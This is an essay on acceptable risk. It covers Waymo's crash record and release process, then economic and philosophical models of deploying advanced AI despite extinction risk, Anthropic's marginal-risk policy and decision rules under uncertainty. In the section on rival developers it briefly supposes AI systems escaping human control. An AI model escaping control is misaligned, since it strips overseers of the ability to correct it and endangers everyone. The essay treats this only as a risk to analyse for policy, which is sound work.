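Much of the benefit of driverless cars is avoiding harm that human drivers would have caused. The usual starting point is positive risk balance, the requirement that a driverless car pose no more risk than a human-driven one (Koopman, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the car-safety standard ISO 21448 lists positive risk balance and ALARP as ways to justify the remaining risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that United Nations and EU rules for automated driving both use human performance as the baseline.

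Positive risk balance and ALARP can lead to different decisions. A car that halved road deaths would meet the positive risk balance test even if a $10 part could halve them again. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would have to fit the part.

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared the lives saved by introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with those saved by waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, with different assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands over the following decades.

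As a simplified example, suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars take over a quarter of the driving. If those cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 1,000 lives a year, so waiting 15 years for better ones leads to 15,000 more deaths. The number is higher if early use also helps engineers improve the cars.

The result depends on early crashes not turning the public against the technology. In the same example, cars that are 90% safer save 9,000 lives a year, and a backlash that delayed them by 20 months would cancel the gain from starting early. Regulators would also have to know that the first cars were 10% safer, and by Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation, confirming so small an improvement in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. The result also depends on society being able to take dangerous cars off the road after the first crashes,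 a condition that may not hold when people make the same argument about delaying advanced AI.

### Waymo on city streets

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has cut injuries by well over 10% compared with human drivers. Its published crash record, which is updated regularly, covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The approximate counts below compare its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

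| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployment | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

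An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

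### Fatal crashes

There is much less evidence on deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and that Waymo directly caused neither. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a worse death rate than the human average of one per 80 million miles.

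At the human rate, 127 million miles would produce 1.6 deaths on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or more deaths about 47% of the time. The true rate could be as low as a fifth of the human rate or as high as four times it, with 95% confidence in each bound. Raifman's comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because it counts every fatal crash that involves a Waymo car. Many crashes involve two vehicles, so human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes more often than once per 80 million miles.

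Crash rates and blame do not show whether a better driver would have avoided these deaths in crashes involving Waymos. In one, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. In another, in August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

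Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need over eight more years to reach that total, though its fleet is growing. For now, the best evidence on deaths is the drop in serious injuries, which usually come from the same kinds of crash.

### How Waymo approves a release

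Crash records come too late to justify a first deployment. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that Waymo, their employer, applies before it releases new software. Some concern performance:

- In simulated conflicts that other road users start, the software should avoid collisions at least about as well as a reference driver, for instance a model of a sober person who is watching the road.
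- Its predicted collision rate, split by severity, has to compare well with a human benchmark.
- The company sets targets for improper stops, traffic violations and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists.

Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis and dealt with known bugs. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, and an internal Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

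The board can also limit exposure by capping the fleet's mileage, introducing the software gradually or excluding conditions such as dense fog. Waymo's usual rate is about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If an update raised that rate tenfold, a cap of a million miles would limit the expected number of injury crashes to about 7.

Outsiders cannot check the decision, because Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets and they combine the twelve results by judgement. They use judgement because they consider a single total for residual risk out of reach at present. The FDA weighs devices in a similar way, but it is assessing another organization's product rather than its own.

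### What a better average can hide

Waymo's human benchmark covers city streets and excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeway driving. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

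Injury counts alone would not have justified California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips, because nobody was hurt. However, similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's fixes. California left the city service running and withdrew only the use with a known, unrepaired fault, much as a device maker might narrow a product's use. Some riders will now make the same trips with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Without published crash rates for driverless freeway trips, no one can tell whether the ban reduces injuries overall. The ban is still a reasonable precaution because the people most exposed are road workers and police officers, who don't benefit from the rides.

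Driverless cars also fail in ways that people seldom do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at once and blocked major intersections, whereas a human error usually affects one car. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises federal findings about a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but reliance on a remote worker created a new way for this mistake to happen.

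Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes found that other drivers caused most of them, and that Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In one, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified for, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches its own car. Police data on human drivers follow the same rule, so it is even-handed, but it leaves out some of the harm caused when a Waymo stops in the wrong place.

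**Average risk can fall while some people face more danger.** Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every remaining victim a child in a school crossing hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The cars would still satisfy positive risk balance. He argues that safety should consist of several conditions that a car must meet separately, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, so that a gain for passengers cannot offset a loss to pedestrians.

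Waymo's record shows no such shift so far. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. However, a regulator who applied Koopman's rule strictly would reject a car that slightly raised the risk to one small group, even if it saved thousands of lives.

The choice of comparison group can also make the system look safer than it is. The human average includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars. Allowing for newer cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Street speeds also affect the comparison. Jacobs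 notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further, since a car with nobody inside has no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes across all driverless operators and found that 28% injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbag deployments fell just as much as injuries and do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo. But empty miles also provide no transport. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California carries no passenger. If that held everywhere,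 the reduction in injury crashes per mile of useful travel would be about 64%.

Cheap, pleasant rides may also increase the total amount of driving. Waymo's page says an 80% increase would cancel the safety benefit, which understates the company's own case. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five times the distance they replace before injuries rose. The cars in Kalra and Groves's study are only 10% safer than human drivers, so an 11% increase would cancel their benefit. The calculation is less favourable for passengers who switch from buses and trains, which are already safer than cars, and nobody can yet do it for deaths.

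## Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against catastrophe

Kalra and Groves's case for introducing imperfect driverless cars relied on society being able to withdraw the cars after the first bad crashes. Nobody could withdraw an AI system after it had destroyed civilisation. There would also be no one left to enjoy its benefits, so an analyst has to multiply each benefit by the chance that people survive to receive it. Those benefits could be much larger than a reduction in road deaths, perhaps including cures for most diseases and economic growth several times faster than today's. But the systems powerful enough to provide them are probably also the most dangerous.

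### Faster growth and a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) built a simple model of this trade-off. While people use an advanced AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, but each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones looks for the T that maximizes expected utility, where utility measures how well off people are and death counts as zero.

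One more year of AI brings extra growth at the price of a small chance of losing everything. The best time to stop is when the two balance:

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad \text{where } v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

Here c is consumption per person, c* is its level at the best stopping time, u(c) is utility, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a value of a statistical life of $10 million is roughly $250,000 per year of life, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v(c) rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should stop using the AI when v(c) reaches g/δ.

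Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. He tries 1% and 2% for δ, values he calls "completely made up". With δ at 1%, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly utility flattens as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Higher values of the parameter γ make utility flatten faster. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

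| Utility, with δ at 1% | Best time to stop | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so people should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Under logarithmic utility, doubling δ, a probability that nobody can measure, changes the best choice from using the AI for 40 years to never using it.

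The answer also differs between rich and poor people. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would gain from using the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, a risk that the average American should refuse.

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction. On the scale Jones uses, utility today is 6 and can never exceed 7. If the choice were between today's living standards forever and an AI that made everyone infinitely rich, people should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. But the economy would also grow without the AI, at about 2% a year. Jones includes this growth in a second version of the model, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or about 7%.

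### Longer lives

In this second version, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, and also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Utility | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
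| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, but in this model an extra year of life does not lose value.

The case for accepting a serious risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances, and on whether the dangerous system is the only way to get them. If safer, specialised AI could halve the death rate by itself, the dangerous system would add only faster growth. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk would then fall from 29% to about 4%.

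Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and his corrected code shows that a pause is best under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. As he says, many people would disagree, and their limits would be stricter.

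### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much of the risk the spending removes. Spending that removed only a fifth of the risk would be worth $20,000 per person, or about 1% of GDP a year.

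The published version of Jones's paper reports that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a newsletter's summary of Jones's results, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half as large as in the main case, 5.9% if the spending is less effective, and 29.5% if future generations are given weight.

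These figures are rough because they extrapolate from a value that economists estimated from small risks at work, but they are still relevant to deployment. If modest spending would greatly reduce the risk, a developer that deploys without spending that money is taking an avoidable risk, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. ALARP applies the same reasoning to factories.

### The deaths that delay fails to prevent

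The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and superintelligence might be able to cure both. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

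His analysis takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, accidents and other remaining causes of death would still limit the average life to about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

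$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also tries discounting future years, and if people valued each year of life 3% less than the one before, the limit would be only 44% even for a gain of 1,360 years. Life expectancy also does not account for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and he adjusts his later models for this.

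Those models also allow people to launch later, after more safety research. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Beyond that point, another year of research would save fewer expected lives than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives these results:

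| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Delaying launch to allow more safety research is pointless if the research is slow, and the delay can be short if it is very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that stage and being ready to pause there, typically for months or a few years. The best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, ill or poor than for those who are young and comfortable.

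The short delays result largely from a simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, since most people alive today are far from old age. If we use the lower rate and let it rise as people age, the best delay in the second row increases from eight months to about ten years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 7%. The case for haste is therefore much weaker than the table suggests, even on a view that counts only living people.

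### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Delaying superintelligence by a few years would harm them very little, because they could still benefit from it once it arrived.

Suppose that launching now would save the 62 million people who would otherwise die in the next year. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 62 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose that 800 billion future people, about 6,000 years of births at today's rate, count equally. Waiting is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 62 million divided by 808 billion, or about 0.008 percentage points (1 in 13,000). Counting future people therefore reduces the extra risk that people should accept to avoid a year's delay by a factor of about 100.

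Bostrom does not dispute this. He points out that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity if they reduced existential risk, and he left the analysis of effects on future generations to later work. In the online discussion of his 2026 paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered", though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

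Concern for future generations can justify delaying advanced AI, but not forever, because other dangers could end civilisation in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against these background risks. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which safe superintelligence would remove. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits 29 years, until the AI risk is about 0.9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept a higher risk.

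When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI also lengthens lives, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ at 3, because all later generations live longer too. Without longer lives, it falls to 0.9%. But his model only compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If people could adopt a safer version in 50 years, almost all later generations would still get the longer lives, so there would be little reason to accept a 90% risk today.

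Whether future people should count this much is a moral question. Some philosophers hold that failing to bring someone into existence wrongs nobody. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government cannot base its policy on counting future generations fully, because reducing the risk of extinction would then be worth almost any sacrifice by people alive today. They add that it doesn't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

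### If rivals will deploy anyway

Jones and Bostrom ask what humanity should do, but a company controls only its own releases. If its rivals will deploy equally dangerous systems anyway, the company can argue that its own adds little risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the strongest form of this argument. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, published in February, dropped that commitment because the total risk depends on every developer, and version 3.4, in force since July, keeps this reasoning. The policy argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could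 then be more dangerous than if the company had not paused. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

The argument that one company's restraint does little to reduce risk works better for some harms than for others. If criminals can choose among four equally useful models, withdrawing one hardly affects them. But if each developer's system has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 3.9% with four systems and 3.0% with three. One company's restraint then lowers the total risk by almost the full 1 percentage point. The reduction would be smaller if the systems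 shared a flaw that made them all fail together.

In this second case, a company that deploys needs to show that its presence makes the other systems safer. To make up for adding a fourth system, it would have to cut the combined risk from the other three by about a third. Safety research that rivals adopt might achieve that, but that is a large reduction, and a company that relies on it should provide evidence. Anthropic's policy requires the company to analyze such benefits when it uses a marginal-risk argument, and commits it to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when the marginal risk is small.

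**Every developer can make the same argument.** Each of the four companies can say that the other three will deploy anyway, so all four deploy and the world bears the full 3.9% risk, even if each company would have preferred that none did. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and recommends outside oversight of all the leading developers. Its position is consistent, but until such oversight exists, every company has, by this argument, the same reason to continue.

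Such reasoning has also gained a larger role in Anthropic's policy over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Since version 3.0, the company has started from a lower level of safeguards for future models and promises stronger ones only if others adopt them or it has a clear lead.

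Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that Anthropic would not keep. They argue that if Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. But dropping the promise does not remove that incentive, because a company that wants to launch will still find a small marginal risk easier to defend than a large absolute one.

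### Baselines that move

There is no agreed baseline to measure marginal risk against. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that, with a new model's help, a certain kind of attack succeeds 6% of the time. With invented figures for the alternatives, the same model could have any of these marginal risks:

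| Baseline | Chance of success | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 5 points |
| AI tools from three years ago | 2% | 4 points |
| The company's previous model | 5% | 1 point |
| The most dangerous rival model | 7% | −1 point |

A company that picks the last row can say its model is safer than what already exists. Its rival can then do the same with a slightly more dangerous model. Raman and colleagues described this slippery slope, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. In the table, the chance of success has already risen from 1% to 7%.

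Comparing a new system with existing ones can be reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport rule known as GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system must pose no more risk than the current state of the art. This works for railways because existing trains have a long safety record and society accepts their risk. A rival's AI model may have been on sale for only three months, and society may not have accepted its risk. Even if a new model is no riskier than its rival, both may be unacceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the world before a certain year, would stop the standard from slipping, but it would also hold a company responsible for dangers that would remain even if it held back.

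Releasing a model can also speed up rivals by showing them what is possible, giving them something to copy and helping them raise money. If a competitor would have needed a year to match the model but now needs eight months, the release is partly responsible for four extra months of risk from the competitor's model. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems, but a risk that the company's own release brought forward is not unavoidable. Restraint might also influence others. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted collective action, while Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers. Nobody has measured either effect, so a company cannot assume that its rivals would behave the same way whatever it did.

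Anthropic does promise to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In that case, its own choice would clearly matter. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. By his formula, even a delay as long as Anthropic's full lead would often be too short for the safety research it was meant to allow.

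## Deciding when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

In Jones's model, the best choice is to use an advanced AI for 40 years or never, depending on the yearly risk he assumes. Developers and regulators can rarely estimate such a risk more precisely than a range. American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify. Its several competing rules can give opposite answers on the same evidence.

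### One decision under several rules

Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 1 unit (say, a trillion dollars) and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs 100 units. The net value of deploying is then 1 − 100p, compared with zero for not deploying, so deployment is worthwhile if p is below 1%. If the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.1% and 1.5%, the net value could be anything from +0.9 to −0.5.

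**Expected value** averages net value over the range of p, weighting each p by its prior probability. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, gives an average p of 0.8% and an average net value of +0.2.

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

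**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option does than the choice that would have been best if the truth had been known. Deploying when p is 1.5% has a regret of 0.5 compared with holding back, while holding back when p is 0.1% has a regret of 0.9 compared with deploying.

| Rule | Deploy now | Never deploy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, uniform prior | +0.2 | 0 | Deploy |
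| Maximin (worst case) | −0.5 | 0 | Do not deploy |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.5 | 0.9 | Deploy |

A decision-maker could also learn more about p before deciding. Someone who learned p exactly would deploy only if it was below 1%. Under the uniform prior, this policy has an expected value of 0.29, which is 0.09 more than deploying now. Delaying to learn p exactly is therefore better than both deploying now and never deploying if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 0.09.

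In this example, minimax regret and expected value with a uniform prior always agree, because both depend on whether the middle of the range is below 1%. If the top of the range were 2% instead of 1.5%, deployment would be the wrong choice under both. The choice of rule can matter less than a modest change in the evidence.

### Choosing a prior

The case for expected value is that it uses the whole range and doesn't let one extreme decide the matter. Economists such as Milton Friedman went further and denied that unknown probabilities need special treatment, since people's choices can always be read as if they had assigned a number to every event. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that his two dogs also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, and that this does not show that the probabilities are well founded. (Knightian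 uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the outcomes but not give their probabilities.)

The usual way to fill the gap is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Sunstein considers arbitrary. The answer also depends on the shape of the distribution, as with the estimate for novel biological weapons. Replacing the uniform prior with a log-uniform one lowers the average p from 0.8% to about 0.5% and more than doubles the value of deploying, to +0.48. Putting 80% of the credence on the top of the range and 20% on the bottom makes the value −0.22, and all three distributions are consistent with the evidence.

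Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that analysts should report the range itself. A precise figure often rests on assumptions that others reject, while weaker assumptions can win wide agreement but usually yield only bounds. If two analysts agree on the range but publish 0.3% and 1.2%, the result is what he calls "dueling certitudes". Publishing the range would show that they disagree about the prior rather than the evidence. Because the range alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy, Manski combines such bounds with an explicit decision rule.

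A range can also leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives these a separate weight and works out when they justify caution. In the example, the known possibilities favour deployment by 0.2. If the unknown ones get a weight of 1%, they would have to make deployment worse than holding back by about 20 to reverse the decision. That is not a large difference for a system that could cause a catastrophe with a loss of 100. But the weight and the assumption that surprises are mostly bad are further judgements.

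### Precaution and what it costs

Maximin is most convincing when caution costs little. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on this idea in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Decision makers should avoid the worst case if:

1. they have no reliable probabilities,
2. they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees, and
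3. the risky option has outcomes they could hardly accept.

Sunstein describes Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, risking being shot for an extra $50 would be foolish. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project just by imagining a disaster.

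Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews major regulations, objects mainly to the second condition. When that condition holds, the principle is close to trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. But the condition seldom holds in real disputes. Removing every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. And a society that spent everything on dangers of unknown probability could have nothing left to address an extremely bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening.

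He suggests that even when nobody knows the odds, we can compare how much worse the worst case is than the alternative with how much we would give up to avoid it. Banning a technology that might gain $2 billion a year or lose $10 million would satisfy maximin, but make little sense. By this test, maximin also does badly in the worked example, because it gives up as much as 0.9 to avoid a loss of at most 0.5. If the loss from the catastrophe were 500 instead of 100, deployment would be worth between +0.5 and −6.5, and caution would look much better.

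In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 paper is more sympathetic, concluding that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be unwise.

Maximin's answer also depends on what counts as the worst case. The −0.5 in the table rests on an upper bound of 1.5% for the chance of catastrophe. If the rule is applied to outcomes alone, the worst case of deploying is the catastrophe, with a net value of −99, and evidence that p was one in a trillion would make no difference. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic avoids this, but, as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic is itself a judgement about probability.

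Holding back can also have a terrible worst case. *The Paralyzing Principle*, by Sunstein, argues that because every option carries risks, anyone who tries to take precautions against all of them will find every option forbidden, including doing nothing. If an AI system might have stopped a pandemic, never deploying it could have a worst case of −0.6, and maximin would then favour deployment. The instruction to take precautions therefore doesn't by itself settle whether to deploy. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a few separate practices, drawn from navigation systems, match people's intuitions about caution better than any single principle.

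### Disliking unknown odds

Some decision makers are cautious about unknown odds without looking only at the worst case. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, people usually prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single estimate of the mix can explain both choices, because if people thought the second urn had fewer red balls than black, they should choose it when black wins. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes as preferring known probabilities to unknown ones.

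A simple version of the rule gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the average. With 20% on the worst case, deployment in the example is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5, or +0.06. With 30%, it is worth −0.01, so the developer should not deploy. If research narrowed the range to between 0.6% and 1.0% and the average stayed at 0.8%, deployment would be worth +0.14 at the same 30% weight. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to collect data, which Gasiola and colleagues wanted.

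But an ambiguity-averse decision maker may choose the more dangerous system. With a 30% weight on the worst case, a rival system with a known 0.9% chance of catastrophe would be worth +0.10. It would beat the first system before the research, even though the first system's chance of catastrophe averages only 0.8%. People would accept a higher chance of catastrophe in order to know the odds, which does not seem to protect anyone.

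*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. If such a person treats a known 0.8% chance of catastrophe as seriously as a neutral person would treat 1.2%, deployment is worth −0.2. Research confirming the 0.8% would not help, because the objection is to the size of the catastrophe, so the developer would have to make the system safer. Risk-avoidance seems closer to what people fear about extinction.

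### When the extremes dominate the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion from expected utility alone. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit sum however unlikely they are. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. If each tenfold increase in harm makes an event 20 times rarer, each step adds half as much expected harm as the one before, and the total is finite. If the event becomes only five times rarer, each step adds twice as much, and the total has no limit.

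Weitzman's argument for why probabilities might fall so slowly goes like this:

1. Future consumption depends on an uncertain process. If economists knew the spread of possible results, very bad results might follow the normal distribution, whose tails are thin.
2. They have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than it looks.
3. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with fat tails, which means that extreme results are much more likely. For example, a normal distribution gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a result six standard deviations below average. If the spread comes from only five observations, the chance is about 1 in 1,100.
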